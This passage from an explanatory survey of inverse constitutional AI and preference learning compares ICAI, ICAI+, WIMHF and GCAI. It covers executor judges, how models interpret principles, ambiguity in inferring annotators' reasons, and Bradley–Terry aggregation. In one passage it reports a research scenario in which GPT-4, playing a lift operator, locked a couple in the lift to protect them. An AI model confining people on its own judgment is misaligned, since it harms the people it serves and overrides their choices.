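Findeis and colleagues also changed or removed parts of ICAI to see how much each contributed. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic datasets and GPT-4o for the flipped AlpacaEval labels, and ran each version six times.

| Dataset | Full algorithm | One neutral prompt, one principle per pair | Five pairs per prompt | Duplicates kept | No testing or filtering |
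|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 87% | 82% | 83% | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned | 92% | 89% | 98% | 94% | 69% |
| Unaligned | 84% | 63% | 69% | 84% | 31% |
| Flipped AlpacaEval | 66% | 66% | 72% | 70% | 41% |

Replacing the testing and filtering steps with a random selection of principles lowered performance by 23 to 53 points, far more than any other change. On the unaligned and flipped data, the judge then did worse than random guessing, so the random principles did not override its default preferences.

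The other changes had mixed effects. Keeping duplicate principles lowered the score on the orthogonal data by seven points and raised it on AlpacaEval by four, while scores on the other two datasets barely changed. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating a principle may help when the judge has a strong bias against it. But results varied so much between runs that a difference of a few points could be chance. For example, scores on the orthogonal data had a standard deviation of 17 points when duplicates were kept.

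### How close readable features come to a reward model

Movva and colleagues tested WIMHF on much larger datasets. They predicted the labels from its sparse features and compared the result with a reward model that they had fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. Across the datasets, the mean AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features' share of the reward model's gain is

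(0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 0.172 / 0.266 ≈ 65%.

Movva and colleagues report 67%, perhaps because they calculated the share for each dataset and then took the average.

The 67% is the features' share of the reward model's improvement over guessing, not the share of the annotators' choices that they explain. AUC measures ranking, so converting it to a number of correct choices takes an extra assumption. If each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the pairs that A won and the pairs that B won, the features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and the reward model's 0.766 to about 70%. Guessing would get 50 out of 100 choices right, so the features would account for about 12 more.

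The estimate for the reward model is realistic. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset, the model correctly predicted 68.6% of the labels, and a version with 8 billion parameters did about the same, at 68.7%. The remaining errors may come from disagreement among annotators, patterns that neither model could learn, or both.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A few readable features can therefore capture most of the predictable pattern in some datasets but miss most of it in others.

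Most of the average loss occurs before WIMHF creates its readable features. A simple regression on the full embeddings achieved 77% of the reward model's gain, a loss of about 23 points. Reducing the embeddings to a few sparse features kept 84% of the regression's gain, or about 65% of the reward model's, which is a further loss of only 12 points.

However, this regression uses the autoencoder's numerical values, not the written descriptions. ICAI's reconstruction accuracy is a stricter test in this respect because a judge must make its choices using the written principles. WIMHF's descriptions match their features only loosely, so a judge given only the descriptions would probably predict fewer labels correctly.

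### Comparing WIMHF with ICAI

Movva and colleagues counted 43 significant features for WIMHF and 28 for ICAI, but the difference varied between datasets. The table shows how many of each method's top ten features were significant. The last two columns give the results with both methods' features in the same regression.

| Dataset | WIMHF alone | ICAI alone | WIMHF, joint regression | ICAI, joint regression |
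|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

The better method depends on the data. WIMHF clearly found more distinct patterns than ICAI on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and Reddit. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, all eight of ICAI's significant features remained significant in the joint regression, while only four of WIMHF's did.

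These counts don't show how many choices each method reproduces. In a large dataset, even a feature with a tiny effect can be statistically significant, while a useful principle may not be significant if another one on the list is nearly the same. The comparison may also favour WIMHF. An AI judge decided which response showed each ICAI feature more strongly, and its mistakes would weaken the measured link between the feature and the labels. WIMHF's values come directly from the autoencoder, so a poor description of a feature doesn't affect them.

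### What compression loses, and when to use a reward model

Findeis and colleagues' test of constitutions of different lengths shows that accuracy is lost when the list is too short to cover every rule, and when ICAI writes an imperfect principle or the judge applies it badly. On synthetic data with three planted rules, constitutions of one, three, five and ten principles reproduced 52%, 75%, 87% and 90% of the choices. A single perfect principle would get its own ten pairs right and about half of the other 20, so its length would limit it to about 67%. The further drop to 52% came from mistakes in writing or applying the principle. With three principles, one for each rule, all of the loss came from such mistakes.

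With real preferences, a short list of principles also leaves out considerations that affect only a few pairs, whereas a reward model can learn many small patterns that are never put into words. Findeis and colleagues therefore say that a reward model may be preferable when accuracy is critical.

That advice assumes there are enough labels to train one. On the flipped AlpacaEval labels, a fine-tuned PairRM scored 38% in the small experiment and 50% in the large one, compared with 66% and 61% for GPT-4o with a constitution. PairRM had already learned ordinary preferences from a much larger dataset, and a few hundred contrary labels were not enough to reverse them. Findeis and colleagues add that its fine-tuning is sensitive to the choice of settings, so different settings might have improved its scores.

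For a developer with tens of thousands of labels, the choice depends more on the dataset and the purpose. On HH-RLHF, replacing a reward model with WIMHF's features would lose most of the reward model's predictive power, which would be hard to justify if the developer only wants to score responses. On Chatbot Arena the loss is small, and the developer gains a model whose weights they can inspect. Movva and colleagues removed questions about mathematics and code before the comparison, so the reward model's advantage is probably larger when annotators care mainly about correct answers.

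## Do the written principles settle the choice, or does the model applying them?

How well a model reproduces preference labels from a constitution depends on both the written principles and the executor, the model applying them. When principles conflict, none applies, or the wording is vague, the label depends on how the executor handles the case. Clifford and colleagues measured how much of the result depends on the executor.

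### Three roles and a split vote

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer reads preference pairs and proposes principles. The annotator model (not the annotator who supplied the original labels) casts each principle's vote on each pair. The executor turns the principles or their votes into a final choice. One language model can play all three roles, which makes it easy to overlook how much the final choice depends on the executor.

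Suppose the household assistant's constitution now has five principles. One user asks whether to give a limping dog paracetamol, which can poison dogs. Response A is "Best not to, poor thing!", while response B warns about liver damage and explains what to do if the dog has already had some. Another user asks how to cut a mango. Response A is one cheerful sentence, and response B is six detailed steps with a warning that the knife can slip. Both pairs get the same votes:

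| Select the response that… | Principle accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote on both new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| warns about a danger | 90% | B |
| is more concise | 75% | A |
| is friendlier | 70% | A |
| uses simpler language | 65% | A |
| gives step-by-step instructions | 60% | B |

A wins both times under majority vote, by three votes to two. B wins both times under priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies. An AI judge would probably choose B for the dog and A for the mango, because a poisoned dog is worse than a cut finger. Most people would agree with the judge, but the constitution doesn't rank one danger above the other.

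### How often the executor changes the answer

Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat), which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a constitution of 30 principles from 520 or 800 training pairs by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved majority-vote accuracy. They then tested five executors on 128 or 400 new pairs.

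The AI judge read the principles and both responses. The other four executors used only the votes: majority vote, priority vote, a decision tree, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table shows average results on the new pairs for plain ICAI and the refined version, ICAI+.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI+ |
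|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With plain ICAI principles, the AI judge beat majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other, so its lead of almost four points is unlikely to be chance. But the two chose different responses in 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them matched the label in each of those pairs, so the difference in accuracy implies that only the judge was right in 15.2% of all pairs and only majority vote was right in 11.4%. When they disagreed, the judge was therefore right only about 57% of the time.

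Part of the judge's lead may come from how the researchers selected the principles. They chose the combination that suited majority vote on the training pairs. Majority vote therefore scored 69.5% on those pairs but almost nine points lower on new ones, while the judge's score fell by only two points. In a separate comparison, selecting principles by ICAI's usual net score reduced the judge's lead on new pairs from 3.0 points to 1.4.

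We also can't tell how much of the judge's 64.5% comes from the principles. Clifford and colleagues did not test the same judges without a constitution, and on ordinary AlpacaEval labels GPT-4o had earlier done slightly better without one. Their prompt asked which response was "better overall" based on the principles, so the judge's own preferences could still affect its choice. In their earlier experiments on individual users and groups, Findeis and colleagues told the judge not to follow its own opinion, even if no rule applied. By contrast, the judge prompt in *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for AI judges, explicitly lets the judge weigh whichever criteria matter for the pair.

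### What ICAI+ changes

ICAI+ changes only how the discoverer produces its principles. The annotator model tries each candidate on a sample of up to 100 labelled training pairs, and the algorithm drops candidates that rarely apply or are usually wrong. In most runs, it discards principles with accuracy below 55% and keeps those above 65% unchanged. For a principle in between, the discoverer sees examples of its errors and successes, then rewrites the principle to correct the errors while preserving the successes.

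The early filtering saves money but is imprecise. The algorithm can reject a principle for low accuracy after only five votes, and a principle with a true accuracy of 65% will get at least three of its first five votes wrong about 24% of the time. The rewriting does seem to help, though. Clifford and colleagues found that majority votes by ten rewritten principles were significantly more accurate than majority votes by ten that had only passed the filter.

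On AlpacaEval, plain ICAI produced principles such as "select the response that includes more specific hashtags", while one from ICAI+ favours the most correct and complete essential information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". The refined ICAI+ principles also applied to more of the training data, with an average of about 51% of pairs per principle, compared with about 14% for plain ICAI. A list of 30 principles therefore produced about 15 votes per pair with ICAI+ and about four with plain ICAI.

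This probably explains much of majority vote's improvement. Ties are common with few votes, and the researchers broke them by choosing response A. Since they also included each pair with the responses swapped, this rule is right half the time on tied pairs. An AI judge can still compare the responses when the principles don't favor either one.

After refinement, the judge's average lead over majority vote was only 0.9 points, and majority vote did better in 7 of the 18 combinations. The remaining lead came almost entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, and averaged about zero for the other five. The judge and majority vote still disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, but the judge was right on only about 52% of those.

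Counting votes doesn't remove the need for judgement, however, because the annotator model in ICAI+ has to decide each time it votes whether detail has become "excessive" or begun to obscure accuracy. An auditor can check the vote count, but not why the model voted as it did.

### Why a small tree can't count votes

Decision trees were the least accurate executor in these experiments, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A tree still looks ideal for an audit, since a person can follow its path from one principle to the next. It could also give warnings priority over brevity, which majority vote can't.

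A tree checks one principle at a time, and each path must end in a choice. In a vote of five, a path can end in A only after three principles have favoured A. If it stopped after two, the other three could all favour B. The tree also needs a separate path for every order in which the deciding votes can occur. There are 20 such orders, just as a best-of-five series in sport can unfold in 20 ways, so the tree needs 20 endings.

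The number of endings a tree needs to reproduce majority vote exactly grows exponentially with the number of principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that it is at least 2^((d−1)/2) for d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, this lower bound is 16,384, while the exact number, from the best-of-29 count, is about 155 million. Priority vote needs only 2d + 1 endings, or 59 for 29 principles, because the tree can stop at the first principle that applies.

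A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to follow a few principles in order of priority and ignore the rest. Consistent with this, the trees fitted with ICAI+ principles made the same choice as priority vote in 95.5% of pairs. If annotators weigh many small considerations together, a small tree will misrepresent how they choose, even though each of its steps is clear.

A readable executor can still be accurate. Majority vote can be stated in one sentence, even though a small decision tree can't represent it. Another option is a weighted vote, which can represent both majority vote (five equal weights) and priority vote (weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1). Clifford and colleagues didn't test a weighted vote, but LightGBM, which can combine votes in much more complicated ways, did no better than majority vote with ICAI+. A more complex formula may therefore add little when there are only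 a few hundred training pairs.

### Whether another model reads the principles the same way

Different models may read the same principle differently, even before an executor combines the votes. Clifford and colleagues took ten plain principles and ten refined ones from each discoverer and had all six models vote on them. When two models both considered a plain ICAI principle applicable, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. The figure for ICAI+ was 73.0%, which the paper's introduction mistakenly gives for plain ICAI.

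Some of this disagreement arises even when the model stays the same. When the same model voted twice on plain principles, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. Changing the model therefore lowers agreement by about another eight percentage points. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the text of a principle doesn't fully determine its meaning.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. On plain principles, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat agreed with each other 78 to 80% of the time, close to the 80.5% average rate at which models agreed with themselves. Every pairing with GPT-5.4-nano agreed only 65 to 67% of the time. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, although the stronger models may also agree with themselves more often than average.

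Some of the remaining variation comes from the wording of the principles. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a political bias rubric with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. An AI judge has to choose one meaning to apply the rubric. A single model can also change its interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. During an imaginary virus lockdown, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because keeping them there might do more harm.

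Findeis and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. They took the GPT-4o constitution that did best on the training half of the flipped AlpacaEval labels and gave it to two Claude models:

| Judge | Without the constitution | With the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

Findeis and colleagues wrote that the constitution transferred well, with some loss. They measured how often each judge matched the labels, while Clifford and colleagues later measured how often models gave the same vote on one principle, so the two results don't contradict each other. Judges that match 70% and 58.9% of the labels could agree with each other on anywhere from 29% to 89% of pairs.

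The flipped labels also make transfer easier, because a judge can succeed by reversing its usual preferences, without interpreting each principle as GPT-4o did. The test used one constitution and only 65 pairs, so a judge choosing at random would score at least 59% about one time in ten. The Claude models clearly changed their behaviour, but the test is weak evidence that they understood the individual principles the way GPT-4o did.

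Changing the model that discovers the principles can change the constitution completely. On PRISM, DeepSeek produced principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included giving cashflow advice and not mentioning previous recipe failures. When each model judged by its own list, DeepSeek was 65.7% accurate and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. When Clifford and colleagues counted votes instead, DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its own preferences had probably made up for a list that seldom applied.

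### What models do when the criteria don't decide

In all these experiments, the AI judge had to answer A or B. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) also let six open-weight models answer that the result was undetermined. They told the models which response was better on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to read the responses. The models could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the models had to answer that the result was undetermined, and the instructions banned majority voting.

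All six models made no mistakes when the criteria didn't conflict. On 1,345 conflicts, however, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these choices depended on which response came first. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both orders, it always chose the one that was better on more criteria, in effect following the banned majority rule.

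These six models answered without a reasoning stage. In a similar test of models with reasoning switched on, Pan and colleagues found only two violations in 9,720 conflicts. They then gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the full text of the responses. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 trials with conflicting criteria. When the instructions didn't specify how to handle trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption that had decided its choice.

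The model could follow the rule against naming a winner when criteria conflict and still name one where people saw a conflict, because it scored the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used 23 MultiPref pairs in which four annotators all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, but in those 16 its own scores showed no conflict, so it had followed the rule.

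### The value of discretion and its cost to an audit

Some of the judge's discretion is useful. The judge in the dog and mango example was more sensible than either voting rule, and no short list of principles could cover every such case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi et al., 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they apply, so someone always has to interpret them. It adds that lawmakers sometimes choose broad wording deliberately, because it can adapt to situations they can't foresee.

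Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often applying principles requires discretion. They had GPT-4o apply 21 general principles to pairs of responses from two safety datasets. In 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses, and in some other pairs no principle favoured either response. Conflicts between principles are probably much more common with an ICAI+ constitution, where about 15 principles apply to each pair and each favours the right response only about 62% of the time on new data.

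Buyl and colleagues accept that discretion is necessary but object that nobody records how annotators and models use it. Courts also interpret vague laws, but they publish reasons, follow precedent and face appeals. If an AI judge answers with only a single letter, an auditor has no comparable record to review.

In an audit, the judge's priorities get mixed up with the annotators'. Suppose the annotators cared far more about safety than brevity, and the constitution contains one principle for each. A judge with the same priorities will reproduce the labels, but the auditor won't be able to tell from the constitution that safety usually took priority. If the judge has different priorities, accuracy will fall, and the auditor may look for a missing principle even though the constitution is complete. Replacing the judge with a newer model could also change the result, even if the constitution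 stays the same.

Developers can reduce this problem without banning discretion. He et al. tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of model judges agree more often, and so did telling the judges which method of interpretation to use. Greater agreement makes the constitution less dependent on a particular judge, though it doesn't show that the shared reading is the one the annotators had in mind.

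Pan and colleagues propose stating the trade-off openly. They tested this on HUMAINE, where people compared responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. Their rule let any criterion count up to twice as much as another and gave a winner only if every permitted weighting produced the same one. This settled 756 pairs in which three criteria outweighed one, about 2.5% of the data. Where the person had also picked a winner, the rule's winner differed from theirs in 3.9% of these pairs, compared with 0.9% of pairs where the criteria didn't conflict. The rule was less reliable on conflicts, but because it was written down, anyone could see which choices depended on it.

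Someone who only wants accurate labels can reasonably leave the final choice to a good AI judge. An auditor has more reason to count votes, since with refined principles this lowers accuracy by only about one point on average. Running the judge as well is still useful, because the pairs where its choice differs from the count show where the constitution leaves the decision open. Clifford and colleagues suggest examining these unstable pairs and revising the principles before training a model on the labels.

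## Do the recovered principles show why annotators chose as they did?

A principle can be right about an annotator by predicting their choices, by naming something that caused those choices, or by stating a rule the annotator would endorse. Reconstruction accuracy measures only prediction.

Prediction, causation and endorsement each need their own evidence. Researchers can test prediction by applying the principle to new labelled pairs. To test causation, they have to change only the feature described in the principle and see whether the choices change. To test endorsement, they have to ask the annotators. Suppose an annotator tends to believe answers that sound confident. A confident tone then causes some of their choices, but they would reject "select the more confident response" as a rule. The same annotator may sincerely endorse "select the more accurate response" after labelling only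 pairs in which both responses were equally accurate. That rule can't have caused those choices, and it doesn't predict them.

### Two constitutions that fit the same choices

Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs in which the longer response always has more examples, and chooses the longer one 80 times. The constitutions "prefer longer" and "prefer more examples" both match 80 labels, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The developer then collects 100 new pairs, and in 60 of these the shorter response has more examples:

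| Pairs | Number of pairs | Labels matched by "prefer longer" | Labels matched by "prefer more examples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| New pairs in which the longer response has more examples | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| New pairs in which the shorter response has more examples | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| All new pairs | 100 | 44 | 80 |

An annotator who cared about length could have given identical labels on the original pairs, but would have reversed the 12–48 split on the 60 separating pairs. Correlated features cause a milder version of this problem in regression, where a few separating pairs determine the weights.

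The new pairs are strong evidence against "prefer longer", but they don't prove that the annotator cared about examples. Responses with more examples may also be clearer, so "prefer clearer explanations" might match 80 of the new labels as well. New pairs can rule out a rival principle only if it predicts different labels for them than the principle being tested does.

Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Findeis and colleagues cite the effect as a limitation of ICAI. Short constitutions are especially prone to it. In their study of biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles, from which one could form about 83 billion different five-principle constitutions. Many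 of those would probably score within a point or two of the best one.

Whether this matters depends on what the constitution is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general condition. They study reward functions, which assign a number to each step that an agent takes. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result that someone wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every two reward functions,

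f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the example, a reward for length and a reward for examples produce the same labels on the original pairs. If the developer only wants to label more pairs of that kind, either reward works. If the developer wants to train a model, one reward will lead it to pad its responses and the other to add examples. An auditor who wants to know the annotator's reason can't rely on either reward.

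Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A better clustering step or a stronger language model therefore can't recover a reason that the labels don't determine. If a model outputs a single reason anyway, that reason depends on assumptions about people already built into the model.

### Wanting the wrong thing or judging it badly

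An annotator who keeps choosing confident but wrong answers may value confidence, or may value accuracy and mistake confidence for it. More preference pairs can't always show which, because the choices depend both on what the annotator wants and on how well they pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. This holds even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

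Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not a reliable way to identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, they argue, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program. Someone who wants accurate answers and is fairly good at recognising them behaves exactly like someone who wants inaccurate answers and is equally bad at getting them. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition, but it would be odd for an account of human motives to depend on the choice of language.

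Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call working back from behaviour to mental states the "inversion problem". Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate it with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student liked the small classes, and it doesn't occur to us that the reason was Brown coming first in the alphabet. A standard preference model that represents both differences has no built-in assumption that class size is the likelier reason.

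Language models have learned many of these intuitions from human writing, which helps explain why the principles ICAI proposes usually sound sensible. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether such intuitions improve predictions. A language model suggested reasons for choosing between options and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The researchers then fitted a preference model to 20 choices from each participant, using only those dimensions. It predicted held-out choices more accurately than a model using ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. However, ten dimensions from principal component analysis, which doesn't use reasons, did about as well on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas, so the gain is weak evidence that the named dimensions were the participants' reasons.

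### When labels mix different people's reasons

A constitution extracted from many annotators may not describe any of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions, mood or biases. If a developer merges the two halves of HH-RLHF, for instance, the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

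They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users are in this group, a principle such as "select the response that leaves out financial aid" could match about 80% of the labels. But it would poorly describe what the other 20% want, and following it could hurt them far more than it helps everyone else.

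Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training under the Bradley–Terry model combines such differences by a voting rule called the Borda count. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives. Suppose the annotators rank a short, a medium and a long response to the same prompt as follows:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
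|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 35% | Long | Medium | Short |
| 25% | Medium | Short | Long |

The medium response beats the short one 60% of the time and the long one 65% of the time, so its average win rate is 62.5%. The short response averages 52.5% and the long one 35%. The reward model would therefore rank the medium response first. "Select the response of moderate length" would be a good summary of the labels, even though three-quarters of the annotators have a different favourite.

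### What a perfect learner would recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the labels contain without assuming that they come from underlying scores. Their answer is the probability, for each prompt and each pair of responses compared in the data, that one response beats the other. A learner with unlimited data can hope to recover these probabilities.

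The Bradley–Terry model can represent them exactly if, for each prompt, the process that produces the winning response is independent of the process that produces the losing one. The score of a response y to a prompt x is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ is how often y appears among the winners and p₋ how often it appears among the losers. A response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. The score measures how over-represented a response is among the winners, whatever the reason.

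Independence is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to fit, but not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that if the model fits a set of preference probabilities, some independent process could have produced the same probabilities. Dependence, such as when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, is therefore a warning, but not proof, that the model doesn't fit.

When the model doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. This approximation can hide strong preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts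 that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

They also show how the choice of pairs limits what a learner can recover from a finite dataset. They define a quantity called connectivity, which is the smallest value that the following ratio can take for any two scoring rules f and g that the learner might consider:

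The ratio is the average squared gap between the score differences that f and g assign to the training pairs, divided by how much f − g varies across the responses of interest.

When connectivity is low, two rules can look nearly the same on the training pairs and still disagree elsewhere. In the case of length and examples, two rules can give identical score differences on all the original pairs, so the connectivity is zero. The bound on the learner's error has connectivity in the denominator, so it guarantees nothing here.

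Connectivity also helps explain results on real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was 82.2% accurate, followed by those trained on Reddit answers (78.4%), PKU-SafeRLHF (74.8%) and HH-RLHF (74.0%). The Reddit model separated responses by smaller score differences than the PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF models did, which should have lowered its accuracy, but its training data had much higher connectivity to the test set. Four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, and the test labels came from another reward model.

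These results assume that the comparisons are independent samples from a single distribution, and the main error bound also assumes that the learner can represent the true scores. The guarantee of recovery covers only the kinds of pairs in the data. Even if every assumption holds, the learner recovers only how likely each choice is, not what caused it or whether the annotator would defend it.

### What annotators say about their choices

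Movva and colleagues checked WIMHF's features against annotators' written explanations in the Community Alignment dataset. WIMHF does not use these explanations. For 5,000 random pairs, an AI judge decided whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in that pair. At least one matched in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

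Both figures are high because each explanation had four chances to match. If the four matches were independent, a single active feature would match about 21% of explanations and a single inactive one about 10%. The difference between active and inactive features is clearly larger than chance, but a third of explanations matched features irrelevant to the pair, so either the explanations were often vague or the judge accepted loose matches.

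The test also measures how the responses differed more than why the annotators chose as they did, because WIMHF finds its features without using the labels. An annotator who writes "I liked the bullet points" will match an active feature for lists even if lists have no effect on choices across the dataset. The result is good evidence that WIMHF finds differences people notice and mention, but the test doesn't check whether the features with the largest regression weights are the ones annotators give as reasons.

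Written explanations are also an imperfect standard. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what usually influences such choices, without direct access to the real cause.

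Movva and colleagues cite this work to explain why even correct features might not match an annotator's explanation. It is also a reason to be cautious when they do match. A language model has learned the same common beliefs, so its guess and the annotator's explanation could agree while both are wrong. This risk is greater for ICAI, where the model guesses the reason for each choice, than for WIMHF, where the model only names a feature that the autoencoder has already found.

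Endorsement can also increase without any improvement in prediction. In one condition of the film experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants keep or remove the preferences the model had inferred. Participants clearly liked the resulting profiles better than profiles based on their choices alone, but accuracy on held-out choices didn't improve (it fell by an estimated 0.7 points). Participants may have preferred a flattering description of their taste, or one they had helped to write.

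### Collecting reasons along with the choices

Annotators' stated reasons can still rule out otherwise plausible explanations. *Beyond Preferences* takes an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators justify their choices. A user writes the nonsense "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says that it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is much longer, names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer response, explaining that the shorter one seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive. A model that saw only the choice might instead infer a preference for detail.

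The paper introduces Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which builds half of its constitution from reasons like this. A language model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles. As in ICAI, the algorithm groups similar principles and tests them with an AI judge, but it tests a summary of the five most central principles in each group instead of one drawn at random. It then calculates

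score = correct votes / (relevant pairs + 9).

The extra 9 in the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 9 out of 10 relevant pairs scores 0.47, while one that is right on 70 out of 100 scores 0.64. So the candidate principles come from the reasons, but they are still selected by how well they predict the labels, and two principles that make the same predictions get the same score.

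The other half of the constitution comes from PRISM participants, who described in their own words how AI should behave before talking to any chatbot. GCAI splits these statements into separate principles and groups them in a way that keeps sizeable minority views represented. It can't test these principles on preference pairs, so it ranks the groups by how closely their members agree. GCAI uses the statements to include concerns that seldom come up in ordinary comparisons. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons.

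The researchers compared ten-principle constitutions produced by GCAI and ICAI. Both methods used the same HelpSteer2 pairs, but only GCAI used the written reasons and the PRISM statements. Of the 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred GCAI's for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three rated GCAI's higher on moral grounding, while two preferred ICAI's.

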